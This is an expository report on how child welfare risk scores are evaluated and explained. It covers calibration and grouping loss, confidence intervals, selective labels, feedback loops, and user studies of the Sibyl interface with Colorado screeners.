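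Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond calibration*, call the resulting error the grouping loss. They start from a standard measure of a prediction's error, such as the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a removal and 0 otherwise. On average this error is the sum of three parts:

- calibration loss, from the gap between the predicted probability and the group's actual rate
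- grouping loss, from differences in true risk among people with the same prediction
- irreducible loss, from chance, which would remain even if the model knew everyone's true risk

Suppose the model predicts 22 percent for all 200 children, so the calibration loss is zero in both counties. In the county where the factor makes no difference, the grouping loss is also zero, and the whole error, 0.22 × 0.78 = 0.1716, is due to chance. In the county where the factor matters, each child's true risk is either 40 or 4 percent, which is 18 percentage points from the prediction, so the grouping loss is 0.18² = 0.0324. The part due to chance is the average of 0.40 × 0.60 and 0.04 × 0.96, which is 0.1392. The total is again 0.1716, so adding the average squared error to the page would not help anyone tell the two counties apart.

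If the page split the group and gave separate removal rates for children with and without the factor, readers would see the 40 and 4 percent rates. Perez-Lebel and colleagues prove that the differences found by such a split set a minimum for the grouping loss. The true spread may be larger, because each half may also mix children with different risks. A split that shows no difference is therefore only weak evidence that the children have similar risks. Splitting them by an unrelated factor would give 22 percent in both halves and leave the real difference hidden.

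Some of the spread comes from the 1 to 20 scale itself, because children with different predicted probabilities can fall in the same band. Perez-Lebel and colleagues show that banding can increase the grouping loss but never reduce it. Banding matters most at the top of the scale, where the bands are wide. Chouldechova and colleagues report that in Allegheny County, two children who both score 19 may differ more in risk than one who scores 6 and one who scores 10. The agency could easily fix this part of the problem by displaying the underlying probability, which it already has.

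Someone must still decide which subgroups to check. *Does calibration mean what they say it means* (2024) defines a score as calibrated within groups if each predicted risk matches the actual rate in every group being checked, and notes that only a perfect predictor could meet this standard for all possible groups. For example, one possible group is the children the agency will later remove, whose removal rate is 100 percent at every score. A reasonable agency would pick a few groups that matter, such as age bands, districts and races.

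Sibyl's page would not help the agency check reliability by race even if it split every chart by outcome, because it charts the model's factors and the developers of the Colorado model had removed race. The agency would have to use its own records. Hospitals have done this kind of check on models already in use. *Assessing calibration and bias of a deployed machine learning malnutrition prediction model* compares one model's calibration by race, gender, hospital and type of insurance, with a correction for the number of comparisons.

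Even if a score were calibrated in every district, endangered children could be more likely to get a high score in one district than in another. For example, a score might have only two values, low for a 10 percent risk of removal and high for a 40 percent risk, and be accurate in two districts. The first district has 100 children at each value and removes 10 + 40 = 50 of them, so 80 percent of the children it removes had a high score. The second has 180 children with a low score and 20 with a high one, and removes 18 + 8 = 26, of whom only 31 percent had a high score. *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) explains that no risk model can avoid such differences while remaining calibrated in groups with different base rates, and argues for keeping the calibration. A score with the same meaning in both districts seems more useful to a screening team, but a supervisor in the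 second district should know that most of the children who will be removed have low scores.

### How much of the rate is chance

If the same agency had received another 200 children just like these, it would probably not have removed exactly 44 of them. A 95 percent confidence interval gives a range for the underlying rate, calculated by a method that captures the true value in about 95 of 100 repeated samples. The textbook formula is p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the observed rate and n is the number of cases. In *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001) found that how often this range includes the true rate varies erratically. With 100 cases, it does so 95.2 percent of the time when the true rate is 10.6 percent, but only 91.1 percent of the time when the true rate is 10.7 percent. The formula also fails when there are no removals. For 0 removals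 among 20 children, it gives a range from 0 to 0, which wrongly implies that such children are never removed.

The Wilson interval, named after a paper of 1927, behaves better. It contains every true rate that would put the observed rate within 1.96 standard errors, with the standard error calculated from the true rate and not from the observed one. For x removals among n children, with z = 1.96, solving for the two ends gives:

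(x + z²/2) / (n + z²) ± z√n / (n + z²) × √(p(1 − p) + z²/(4n))

With 44 removals among 200 children, the midpoint of the interval is 45.92/203.84, or 22.5 percent, and the margin on each side is 5.7 percentage points, so the interval runs from about 17 to 28 percent. Smaller groups with nearly the same rate have much wider intervals.

| Removals | Displayed rate | 95 percent Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
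| 44 of 200 | 22% | 17 to 28% |
| 13 of 60 | 22% | 13 to 34% |
| 4 of 20 | 20% | 8 to 42% |
| 2 of 9 | 22% | 6 to 55% |
| 0 of 20 | 0% | 0 to 16% |

With 4 of 20 children removed, the true removal rate could plausibly be lower than the typical rate for a score of 15 in the trial county, or close to the 48 percent for a score of 20.

Brown and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or the similar Jeffreys interval for groups of 40 or fewer. For certain true rates close to zero, a nominal 95 percent Wilson interval contains the true rate only about 84 percent of the time. In a group of 200, this happens when the true rate is roughly 0.09 percent, which could occur at a score of 1 but not at 17.

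Chance also affects comparisons between neighboring scores. If the true removal rates were 19 percent at a score of 16 and 22 percent at 17, a page based on 200 children at each score would show a higher rate for 16 than for 17 nearly one time in four. A few such reversals along the scale do not indicate a bad model. Van Calster and colleagues cite a suggested minimum of 200 people with the event and 200 without it for a precise calibration curve. An agency that removes about 2 percent of children, as in the Colorado trial, would need data on about 10,000 children to reach 200 removals.

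Splitting the group into subgroups makes chance a bigger problem, though a large difference can still be distinguished from chance. The interval for 40 removals among 100 children runs from 31 to 50 percent, and the interval for 4 among 100 runs from 2 to 10 percent, so they are far apart. But a builder who split the group by each of 400 factors would find about 20 differences that passed the usual 5 percent significance test even if none of the factors mattered. So it's better to choose the subgroups in advance, or to correct for the number of comparisons as the malnutrition study did.

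All of these intervals are a little too narrow for child welfare data, because the formula treats each child's outcome as independent. Allegheny County's data had about two children for every referral, and siblings' outcomes are closely linked. In the extreme case, if the 200 children were 100 pairs of siblings and each pair always shared an outcome, the agency would have only 100 independent cases, and the interval would run from 15 to 31 percent instead of 17 to 28.

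The interval also estimates only the group's rate, so an individual child's risk can fall outside it. In the county where the true risks are 40 and 4 percent, the interval of 17 to 28 percent doesn't contain any child's risk. Adding more cases would narrow the interval, but it still wouldn't contain any child's risk.

Models can produce an interval for each person's estimate. Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models*, cite a tool for head injuries that gives a 54-year-old patient a 59 percent risk of death or severe disability within six months, with an interval from 48 to 69 percent. The interval reflects how much the estimate might have differed if the developers had used a different sample of patients. It tends to be wider for people with unusual combinations of factors, because the sample included fewer patients like them.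 Riley and colleagues want developers to routinely report this uncertainty, but they don't think doctors should always pass it on to patients.

This would help a screening team see when a score is based on little evidence, but it would not show the uncertainty that comes from the choice of factors in the model.

### What the page would need

An agency already has most of the information missing from the display. The counts, base rates and predicted probabilities are in the records the builder uses to make it. Finding causes would take a separate study, and no display can determine an individual child's true risk.

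| Question about the score | What the page of past cases gives | What someone would have to add |
|---|---|---|
| How common is this factor among children with a score of 17? | A direct answer | The number of children in the group |
| How likely is a child with this factor to score 17? | No answer | The factor's share among all cases and the share of cases that score 17 |
| How much does this factor count in the model? | No answer | The model's weights, or contributions such as those on Case-Specific Details |
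| Would changing this factor prevent a removal? | No answer | A study of causes, such as a trial |
| Does the predicted probability match what happened? | The observed rate only | The predicted probability for the group |
| Do children with higher scores have more removals? | An answer for readers who look up every score | All twenty rates in one chart, or the AUC |
| Will the model do as well on new cases? | No answer if the page includes training data | Rates from held-out families or later referrals |
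| Do children with the same score have the same risk? | No answer | Removal rates for subgroups chosen in advance |
| How far could the rate be off by chance? | No answer | The number of cases and an interval |
| How certain is the estimate for this child? | No answer | An interval for the child's own estimate, which would still depend on the model's factors |

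## Why recorded outcomes are an imperfect check on a score

A page of past cases shows how often an agency removed children, not how often children came to harm. The agency removes a child when a caseworker decides the home is too dangerous and a judge agrees. Some removed children would have been safe at home, and some children left at home are being abused. A larger group of past cases narrows the interval around the removal rate but doesn't correct either mistake.

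Descriptions of a score often blur the difference between the recorded outcome and the harm it stands for. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services defines the predicted event as a safety problem so serious that a judge orders the child's removal within two years. The county's public web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, instead describes the score as the likelihood of "a child experiencing harm" in that time. The first definition matches the data behind the model, but the second is closer to what screeners want to know.

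De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, call this mismatch the construct gap. They point out that an agency can reduce many risks to a child without separating the family. A team that screened in only children likely to be removed from their families would miss others whom a lighter intervention could help. They also cite a health care model that used patients' future costs as a stand-in for medical need. Black patients often cost less than white patients with similar needs, so the model could rank healthier white patients above sicker Black ones. A display of past cases could have shown perfect agreement between predicted and actual costs even though the ranking by need was wrong.

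### Outcomes that depend on an earlier decision

A label is the recorded outcome that a model learns to predict. Researchers call labels selective when an earlier decision determines whose outcomes anyone can see. In the standard example, bail, a court can find out whether a defendant it released committed another crime, but not whether a defendant it detained would have. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that the problem extends well beyond criminal justice, especially to decisions that screen people in or out. The older medical term for a closely related problem is verification bias. As *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) explains, estimates of a test's accuracy can be wrong if doctors establish the true diagnosis only for patients they select for a more definitive test.

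In child welfare, the earlier decision is the screening decision, since a removal mostly follows an investigation. In *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues (2019) describe the second version of Allegheny County's model. Of their 82,211 records, they trained and tested the model on the 45,801 that screeners had sent for investigation. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) distinguish two probabilities in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*. A screener wants P(Y = 1 | X), the chance of the outcome given the child's factors, but a model trained only on investigated cases estimates P(Y = 1 | X, D = 1), the chance for a child with those factors whom a worker has also decided to investigate.

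The screening decision also affects the removal rate on a page of past cases. Suppose that 100 children have the same score. The agency screens in 60 of them and removes 15. It screens out the other 40 and removes 1, perhaps after a later report. The page shows a removal rate of 16 percent. If the agency had screened in 90 of the same children, and the removal rates had stayed at 25 percent for investigated children and 2.5 percent for the rest, the page would show about 23 percent.

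| Children screened in | Removals after screening in | Removals after screening out | Displayed rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 of 100 | 7.5 | 1.75 | 9% |
| 50 of 100 | 12.5 | 1.25 | 14% |
| 60 of 100 | 15 | 1 | 16% |
| 90 of 100 | 22.5 | 0.25 | 23% |

The children are the same in every row. The first row uses the Colorado trial county's screening rate, and the second uses the national average, which Grimon and Mills put at about 50 percent. If a county used another county's page of past cases, the outcomes on that page would also reflect the other county's screening policy.

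The 23 percent is probably too high, because the team presumably had reasons for choosing the first 60 children. If the agency removed only 10 percent of the additional 30, the page would show 18 percent. An agency could make the effect visible by showing the two groups separately, with 15 removals among 60 investigated children and 1 among 40 others.

*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) distinguishes outcomes that exist for everyone but are hidden for some people from outcomes that occur only after a particular decision. Abuse is the first kind, because a child can suffer it whether or not anyone investigates. Removal is close to the second kind. A screened-out child with no recorded removal may be safe, or may be in danger that nobody has seen.

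### Estimating the missing outcomes

If the agency had investigated all 100 children, it would still have removed the same 15 and might have removed anywhere from none to all of the 40 it did not investigate. Without further assumptions, the removal rate could be anything from 15 to 55 percent. *Hidden Tails* (2026) calculates the lower and upper limits of such a range for the average loss in the worst cases, and ranks missing outcomes by how useful they would be to collect.

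A common way to get a single figure is to give more weight to investigated children from groups that the agency investigates less often. Suppose that 40 of the 100 children are infants and 60 are older. The agency investigated 36 infants and removed 12, and investigated 24 older children and removed 3. Each investigated infant then counts as 40/36, or 1.11, infants, and each investigated older child as 60/24, or 2.5, older children. The estimate for all 100 is 12 × 1.11 + 3 × 2.5 = 20.8 removals, or about 21 percent. The unweighted rate among investigated children is 25 percent, which is higher because infants are overrepresented among them.

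This method can fail when screeners never investigate a certain kind of report, because there is then no investigated child of that kind to give the extra weight to. De-Arteaga and her colleagues argue that this is common when experts make the decisions, because they dismiss the cases they find easy.

The method also assumes that investigated and uninvestigated children with the same recorded factors are alike. But screeners know things that the data may leave out, such as what the caller said. If they picked the 24 older children because the callers sounded alarmed, the other 36 are probably safer, which would make 21 percent too high. When decision-makers have such extra information, *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) offers only partial identification, meaning a range of possible answers. It gives a single answer only by assuming that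 the recorded factors account for the selection.

In 2018, De-Arteaga and colleagues tested how much selective labels distorted a model in Allegheny County. They trained one model to predict whether workers would screen a child in, and another to predict removal among the children who had been investigated. The removal model gave fairly low risks to children whom, according to the first model, workers would almost certainly screen out, although it had learned nothing directly about such cases. This is reassuring, but only a small number of screen-outs were that predictable, and the two models could agree because screeners and investigators overlook the same dangers.

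The study also included a partly simulated version of the data, in which workers correctly screened out many more children. The removal model did badly on the screened-out children, but a test on investigated children alone did not reveal the problem. A page of past cases limited to investigated children wouldn't reveal it either.

As a remedy, the researchers proposed accepting the workers' decision as the outcome wherever workers consistently screen out the same kind of case. The 2021 paper extends this idea to cases that workers consistently screen in. Only one worker decides each hotline case, so the researchers had to estimate whether others would agree. They trained a model to predict decisions and checked whether its confident predictions depended on the past choices of many workers or only a few. They found cases that workers treated as high-risk but whose risk a model trained on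 removals did not fully reflect, and the combined model was significantly more precise on them. Whether that is an improvement depends on why the workers agree. De-Arteaga and colleagues acknowledge that shared prejudice would produce the same consistency as shared expertise, and that the data don't show which one is the cause.

### When a displayed rate changes later outcomes

A screening team that sees a removal rate of 16 percent may decide it is high and start investigating 90 of every 100 children with the score. Two years later, the displayed rate is 23 percent. The increase seems to the team to confirm that it was right to worry, although the children are no different from before.

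The reverse happens at a low score. Suppose the agency used to investigate 40 of every 100 low-scoring children and remove 2, and now investigates 20 and removes 1. The removal rate for high-scoring children has gone from 8 times the rate for low-scoring children to about 23 times. The unchanged model now seems much better at separating children by risk.

In this example, the loop can't push the rate at the high score above 25 percent, even if the team investigates every child, as long as investigators make the same decisions as before. The rate could go higher if the score also influenced their decisions, which is a good argument for not showing it to them.

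Some agencies have deliberately tied the decision to the score. In the second version of Allegheny County's tool, a referral was to be investigated by default if it scored above 17 and involved a child aged 16 or younger, and a supervisor who disagreed had to document the reason. The tool recommended screening out a referral if the highest score was below 11 and every child was at least 12. According to Vaithianathan and colleagues, the first rule covered 24 percent of referrals and the second covered 4 percent. Supervisors could override both, but the score still partly determines the outcomes recorded under such rules.

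The loop gets worse when developers retrain a model on those outcomes. Researchers call a prediction performative when it influences what it predicts. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) studies an extreme version, in which a decision-maker sees outcomes only for people whose scores pass a cutoff. The paper describes learning from those people alone as the naive solution. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) cites earlier research in which people relied too heavily on a model and a later version, trained on the resulting data, raised more false alarms.

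### When help makes a good warning look false

A prediction can also prevent the event it predicts. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) gives the example of a hospital that predicts which patients will have to return after going home. A high-risk prediction can trigger extra care, and if the care works, the patient stays well and the prediction looks wrong.

Suppose the 60 investigated families in the group of 100 children get better support, so that the agency removes 6 children instead of 15. The page would then show a removal rate of 7 percent, and a reader who compared this with the predicted 16 percent would conclude that the model overestimates risk. *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County* (Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, 2023) lists lower rates of removal and repeat referral among the county's aims for its tool, so achieving those aims would make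 the tool's predictions look less accurate.

The two effects can also cancel out. If the agency investigates 90 children instead of 60, and better support lowers the removal rate among them from 25 to 17.5 percent, the number of removals will barely change, going from 15 to about 16. Someone who looked only at that number would miss both the large rise in investigations and the improvement in support for families.

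Coston, Mishler and colleagues (2019) studied this problem with more than 30,000 calls to Allegheny County's hotline. In *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness*, they argue that a screener needs to know what is likely to happen if the agency does not investigate. The data includes removals only for investigated cases, so they used a new report to the hotline within six months as the outcome instead. They trained one model on all the calls and a second only on the calls the agency had screened out, so that the second would estimate risk without an investigation.

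When they compared the predictions with the recorded outcomes, the first model seemed well calibrated and the second seemed to overestimate risk. But the recorded outcomes included families whom the agency had already helped. The researchers therefore used doubly robust estimation, which starts with an estimate of every child's risk without an investigation. For each screened-out child, it then adds a correction:

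(what happened − estimated risk) / chance that the agency screens out a child like this

If the estimated risk is 0.3 and the chance of a screen-out is 0.5, a child with a new report gets a value of 0.3 + 0.7/0.5 = 1.7, and a child without one gets 0.3 − 0.3/0.5 = −0.3. Neither value can be a probability for one child, but averaging such values over many children gives the right rate if either the risk estimates or the screening chances are correct.

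This method gave the opposite result. The second model was well calibrated, and the first underestimated risk. In a simulation where Coston and colleagues knew how cases would have ended without help, 40 percent would have ended badly, but only 17 percent did in the records. Checking against the records again made the wrong model look better.

Nobody knows the truth about the real calls, so the researchers also compared the models with social workers' later decisions. If the agency had screened in the half of the calls that the first model rated riskiest, it would have screened out nearly 50 percent of the cases that ended in removal. With the second model, it would have screened out 27 percent.

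These results depend on the assumption that the data includes everything that affected both the screening decision and the later outcome. That assumption is more plausible here than in many datasets because the records covered the type of allegation and workers' ratings of danger, but no one can test it. A new report is also only a rough measure of harm.

### Old outcomes under new policies

Outcomes take two years to observe, but displays often use data much older than that. The model in the Colorado trial was built from referrals made between 2010 and 2014, and Grimon and Mills tested it from November 2020 to March 2022. In the meantime, an agency's rules and the families reported to it can change.

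Suppose a new director tells investigators to try support at home before asking a court to remove a child, and the removal rate among investigated children falls from 25 to 15 percent. The removal rate for the 100 children would fall from 16 to 10 percent even if their homes were as dangerous as before. A page built from older cases would still show 16 percent, and a page that combined both periods would show a rate that matched neither policy. Showing a separate rate for each year would help readers notice the change.

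Changes in record-keeping can affect the scores themselves. The classification of mental health diagnoses changed between the two versions of Allegheny County's tool, and the developers could not match the new categories to the old ones. They dropped most of those factors, along with all the data on public benefits. If a builder runs a model on old records whose categories have since changed, a child in a past case may get a score of 17 for reasons that would produce a different score today.

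### What casenotes and risk assessments show

Caseworkers also write notes about families and fill in risk assessments, which are standard forms for rating dangers and strengths. Several studies have compared these records with each other or with case outcomes.

*How to Train a (Bad) Algorithmic Caseworker* (Saxena, Repaci and colleagues, 2022) reanalyzed 2,000 cases from Washington State. Each case included the worker's ratings on a form, the Washington Assessment of Risk Model, and earlier researchers' numerical coding of the worker's notes. Workers rated home safety as no risk in 31.5 percent of the cases whose notes described an unsafe home, and economic hardship as no risk in 27 percent of the cases whose notes described hardship. Conversely, they rated a child's inability to protect himself or herself as a moderate or higher risk in 45 percent of the cases whose notes indicated that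 the child could do so.

Saxena and colleagues warn that these percentages don't measure the form's accuracy, since the same worker filled out the form and wrote the notes. The two records can also differ and both be right. A worker might rate sexual abuse as high-risk on the form because it happened, and write in the notes that the child is no longer in danger because a parent has stepped in. The study is better evidence that agency files use "risk" in more than one sense than that either record is wrong.

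The study also found that, of the items on the form, a poor rating for the parent's cooperation with the agency was among the strongest predictors of the overall risk rating, with an odds ratio of 1.52. A parent who turns a caseworker away may be hiding something, or may have had bad experiences with the agency. Since the same worker rates both cooperation and overall risk, the link may partly reflect consistency in that worker's opinions. This matters for removal rates because, according to earlier research the paper cites, a caseworker's opinion of risk may account for most of the variation in removals.

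Moon, Saxena and colleagues (2024) tested risk assessments against a later outcome in *Beyond Predictive Algorithms in Child Welfare*. They used records of 277 families from a Midwestern agency that tries to reunite children with their parents, and trained models to predict whether each case would end in reunification. The records included scores from two common assessments, one that asks parents about their attitudes and one that caseworkers fill in. The best model that used only these scores was right 86.4 percent of the time, but most families were reunited, and a model that predicted reunification for everyone was just as accurate. The best assessment-only model identified 16.7 percent of the cases that did not end in reunification. A model based on the topics in caseworkers' notes identified 35.7 percent, but made more mistakes about families who were reunited.

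The accuracy figures imply that 16.7 percent was 1 case out of 6 and 35.7 percent was 5 out of 14, so chance alone could explain the difference. Reunification is also a court's decision, and caseworkers use these same scores and notes as evidence when they recommend it. Poor predictions could mean that the assessments miss important risks, or that the decisions depend on other things, such as which services a family completed. The result seems too weak to support Moon and colleagues' case for moving away from predictive scores in child welfare, particularly for the Colorado and Allegheny models, which use years of agency records instead of these two assessments.

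Casenotes aren't a more reliable standard. In *Rethinking "Risk" in Algorithmic Systems Through A Computational Narrative Analysis*, Saxena, Moon and colleagues (2023) used software to find recurring topics in the notes of a Midwestern agency. They concluded that a family's risks change during a case, so an estimate made at one moment is incomplete. They also concluded that close surveillance by the agency can add to a family's difficulties. But they found biases in the notes and cautioned against using them to train models that predict maltreatment.

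### The case for using removal anyway

Developers know about these problems. Vaithianathan and colleagues write that there are "valid concerns" that a model like theirs predicts the system's response rather than the underlying risk to the child. They chose to predict removal because the other outcomes in an agency's files seemed worse. Grimon and Mills make the same argument about the Colorado model. Although removal involves discretion, they call it one of the "relatively firm" signs of severe concern an agency has.

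The first version of Allegheny County's tool also included a model that predicted whether someone would report a screened-out child again. Anyone can make a report, whereas a court-ordered removal at least requires several people to look at the evidence. High scores on this model sometimes reflected custody disputes, in which relatives call the hotline repeatedly. Black children are also most overrepresented at the referral stage, so predicting referrals carried that imbalance into the score. The county dropped this model in the second version.

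Another defense is that developers can compare scores with records from outside the agency, as both teams did with hospital data. A hospital can record a child's injury even if the agency never investigated the family. Moon and colleagues object that the agency probably intervenes in high-risk families, which could affect what happens to the children. The objection is fair, but an intervention that worked would make the link between scores and injuries look weaker than it is.

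Experts can also judge the cases whose outcomes are missing. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes*, a 2026 study of patients' neurological recovery, had a similar problem because treatment decisions determined which patients' recovery could be observed. The researchers tested their models on recorded outcomes where these were certain, and used experts' judgments of what would have happened for the rest. A child welfare agency could ask experienced workers to review a sample of screened-out referrals. Their answers would be educated guesses, but they would cover the 40 children in every 100 for whom the removal rate is least informative.

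## What users said about these displays in small studies

Sibyl's designers asked Colorado screeners about the page of past cases twice, first as a mock-up and later as part of a working prototype. Both times the screeners preferred the page that lists what raised or lowered the current child's score. They thought the page of past cases had too much information for a screening meeting but might help with training and with finding gaps in services.

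According to Zytek's thesis, nine people took part in two days of observation, 19 in a one-day session with the unexplained score, the same 19 in five months of interviews about designs, and 25 in three weeks of user studies. Twelve of those 25 had never worked in child welfare screening.

### What the screeners asked for

After the session with the unexplained score, Zytek and colleagues held an open discussion with the 19 screeners and supervisors. The researchers first asked whether more information would help, and what kind, then suggested possibilities such as the importance of each factor, answers to "what if" questions and comparisons with past cases. The screeners were sure they wanted to know why the model gave its score, how much each factor mattered and roughly what steps the model takes. They also liked the idea of seeing what could change about a child to lower the risk, but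 a model that hasn't learned causes can't show this.

Some users wanted to see similar cases they had dealt with before, but others thought this would be too much to take in during a few minutes. Zytek and colleagues list no request to see how factors varied among children with the same score. The Factor Distributions page was the designers' own idea.

### Comments on the mock-ups

The designers drew five pages and discussed them with the screeners. The screeners were most interested in Case-Specific Details, the page about the current child's score, so the designers kept it as the page that opens first. Screeners normally list risk factors and protective factors side by side when they discuss a family, and the designers added a view that does the same.

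Screeners said that the two pages under "About Model", Factor Distributions and Factor Importance, each showed too much information to use during a decision, and suggested using them for training. They also suggested using Factor Distributions to look for gaps in the county's services.

The page does seem better suited to training than to meetings because, unlike Case-Specific Details, it is identical for every child with a given score. A screener who has looked up a score of 17 once will learn nothing new when the next child scores 17. A new employee could go through all twenty scores in an afternoon and learn roughly how often removal followed each one, which would address the complaint about the score's meaning without taking up meeting time.

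The charts also suit planners looking for gaps in services. Suppose that 60 of the 200 children with a score of 17 have a parent with a recorded drug problem, and that the county has treatment places for 15 parents. The chart shows the planner what share of these high-risk families have the problem. The planner doesn't need to reverse the percentage with Bayes' rule, as someone would to find out what score such a family is likely to get, but would still have to find out how many of the parents already get treatment elsewhere.

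Zytek and colleagues did not test the page in either role, so these suggestions are only comments on a drawing. In her thesis, Zytek warns that developers who ask for open feedback on their own ideas tend to get generic "yes we like it" answers. People find it hard to imagine using information they have never had, and they lose nothing by accepting a page they can ignore. The screeners were more critical than that, but saying a page might be good for training is also a polite way to reject it.

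### The page of similar cases

The fifth mock-up, Similar Cases, showed individual children instead of a group with the same score. It displayed timelines for the current case and the most similar past cases in rows on a shared scale, with every referral, investigation and removal marked. The designers hoped that showing how past cases had turned out would build trust. One team had said that the score could be dangerous for people who looked only at the number, and the designers hoped to ease this ethical worry by letting them look more deeply into a case.

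The search for neighbors gave every factor equal weight, which Zytek and colleagues describe as a choice made for design purposes. The weighting would need to change before anyone relied on the results. The model has a separate yes-or-no factor for each age band, so a three-year-old and a four-year-old differ on two factors, their own age bands, while a child with an active court case and a child without one differ on only one. If the search used the model's own factors, a small difference in age could separate two children more than a court case does. The many factors that hardly affect the score would also count as much as those that determine it.

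The screeners objected to the page itself, regardless of the weights. They said child welfare practice discourages basing decisions about a family on past cases that seem similar, because this can lead to bias or self-fulfilling prophecies. For example, the page might show two similar families whose children the agency removed. The team takes this as a warning and investigates, which makes a third removal more likely. That removal then goes into the records and appears on the page for the next similar family. If prejudice contributed to the first two removals, the team would unknowingly repeat it.

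A removal rate for a whole group can also reinforce itself by influencing later decisions, but the screeners are not reported to have raised this concern about Factor Distributions. A rate based on 200 children changes little with each new case, and it is less vivid than two or three detailed family histories. Zytek and colleagues mention that a page showing such histories could encourage representativeness bias, the habit of judging a case by how much it resembles another.

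County officials thought the page could be useful after a decision, when someone reviews an odd score. Reviewers had already used similar comparisons to justify unusual predictions. The officials wanted more detail about what had happened in each case, so the designers replaced their first draft with timelines. Using past cases to justify a score is a little worrying, because a reviewer who looks for supporting cases will probably find some. To test the score, a reviewer would need to see all the close matches, including the ones that ended differently.

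The designers left Similar Cases out of the user studies, so they have no data on whether it would have biased anyone. The screeners' objection is a prediction by people who know the work well. Zytek's later version of Sibyl includes a page for similar cases, but she turns it off for child welfare. In her thesis, she cautions that such pages in general may set up unfair comparisons between people and may reveal private information, and a timeline of someone else's investigations and removals could do both.

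### What 25 people thought of the prototype

The researchers tested the other four pages in two user studies. The first had 12 data scientists and social scientists, recruited to catch basic design problems before the screeners took part. The second had 13 of the Colorado screeners. Everyone watched a short video about Sibyl and then received seven case descriptions, each with a risk score and the four pages. The descriptions were real hotline reports with the names changed, but the factor data was artificial. In one report, a teacher says that a five-year-old often comes to school with bruises, and that her mother became aggressive when asked about them.

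After each case, participants chose whether to screen the report in or out and said how confident they were, how much the score had affected them and how much they trusted it. They also ticked any pages they had found helpful. The screeners completed 73 of a possible 91 case analyses, and the scientists completed 75 of a possible 84.

| Page | Screeners who found it helpful (73 analyses) | Scientists who found it helpful (75 analyses) |
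|---|---|---|
| Case-Specific Details | 91.8% | 90.7% |
| Factor Distributions | 20.5% | 8.0% |
| Sandbox | 16.4% | 22.6% |
| Factor Importance | 0% | 0% |

The preference for Case-Specific Details is too large to be due to chance, and participants could tick as many pages as they liked. But that page opened first, and some participants may never have looked at the others, particularly if they worked at a screener's usual speed. The screeners also liked it best in the interviews, but it was the first page in the mock-ups too, so neither result shows how much its position helped.

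The 20.5 percent for Factor Distributions is harder to interpret. It represents 15 of the 73 analyses, and the published percentages don't show how those 15 were spread among the 13 screeners. Three screeners could have used the page in five cases each, or all 13 could have found it helpful, almost all of them only once. A page that teaches people what the scores mean would likely produce the second pattern, because people would stop needing it once they had learned. In that case, the page would be far more successful than 20.5 percent suggests.

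The scientists ticked Factor Distributions as helpful in only 6 of 75 analyses, so at least half of them never ticked it. This is slightly surprising, because people who work with data should be more familiar with box plots than social workers are. If all the analyses were independent, a difference as large as the one between 15 of 73 and 6 of 75 would occur by chance roughly 3 times in 100. But each person contributed several analyses, so the evidence for a real difference is weaker than that.

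Zytek and colleagues suggest two reasons for the low figures. Screeners are used to deciding quickly and may not have time for more than one page. Information about the model as a whole may also be of little relevance during a case and more helpful beforehand. The researchers noticed that the screeners had almost no interest in how the model worked and wanted to know about the child.

### Trust and reliance

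The screeners wrote 56 answers to a question about what had made them trust the model more or less. Zytek and colleagues set aside three that didn't match the level of trust the screener had reported, and sorted the rest into twelve themes. Of the 41 answers about greater trust, 21 referred to something on Case-Specific Details, such as a particular risk factor or the number of factors listed. In another 13, screeners said the score or its explanation agreed with their own view. One answer mentioned the Sandbox, and the other six were general remarks about having more information or understanding.

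None of the themes concerned the Factor Distributions page, although it was meant partly to build trust. The screeners' answers were about the case they were working on, not the model's past performance.

The 13 answers about agreement also show why more trust is not always an improvement. A score that matches a screener's own judgment doesn't change the decision. The score can help only when it differs from that judgment and is right, but in the earlier sessions screeners had tended to disregard it when it conflicted with their intuition. Researchers define appropriate reliance as following a model when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. Trust ratings can't measure this because they don't depend on whether the model was right.

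The two groups gave Case-Specific Details almost identical ratings but differed more in how much they relied on the model. The scientists said they had used it "a lot" or "a great deal" in 46.4 percent of cases, compared with 15.6 percent for the screeners. One scientist did not understand a case description and deferred to the model completely. Another used the score to justify screening out a report without looking at all the factors in detail. A test on people without screening experience would therefore have been a poor guide to how much screeners rely on the model.

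### Why the ratings say little about decisions

Participants made 148 decisions to screen in or out, but nobody could check whether they were right. The hotline reports came from real families, but the factor data described artificial children, so there were no investigations or removals to compare the decisions with. Every participant also had both the score and Sibyl, so there was no comparison group with only the score. Zytek and colleagues say that measuring changes in decision quality would be possible but was outside the scope of their paper. CSDA's *Research exploring how to explain machine learning scores for child welfare screening*, a summary from the New Zealand research center where the model's lead developer works, also lists Sibyl's effect on decisions as future work.

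Without that measurement, a page that users rated highly could have improved their decisions, worsened them or left them unchanged. For example, Zytek and colleagues think the order of the factors on the Case-Specific Details page could change decisions, because people give too much weight to what they saw most recently or remember best. A screener who saw the protective factors first might screen out a family that a screener who saw a different order would screen in, and both might tick the page as helpful. A plausible list of risk factors could also make a screener more comfortable with a wrong score.

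Combining real reports with artificial factors may also have caused some distrust. One screener complained of discrepancies between the referral and the information in the tool. According to Zytek, the screeners regularly checked that Sibyl matched the hotline report. A mismatch in the study could simply result from the artificial factors, whereas in a real case it could be a useful sign that the records were wrong or out of date.

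The artificial data weakened the test of Factor Distributions most. Participants could still judge whether the list of factors in Case-Specific Details was easy to follow and seemed relevant to the child. But they could learn nothing about their county from a removal rate for artificial children, so the 20.5 percent is a rating of the idea and the layout of Factor Distributions.

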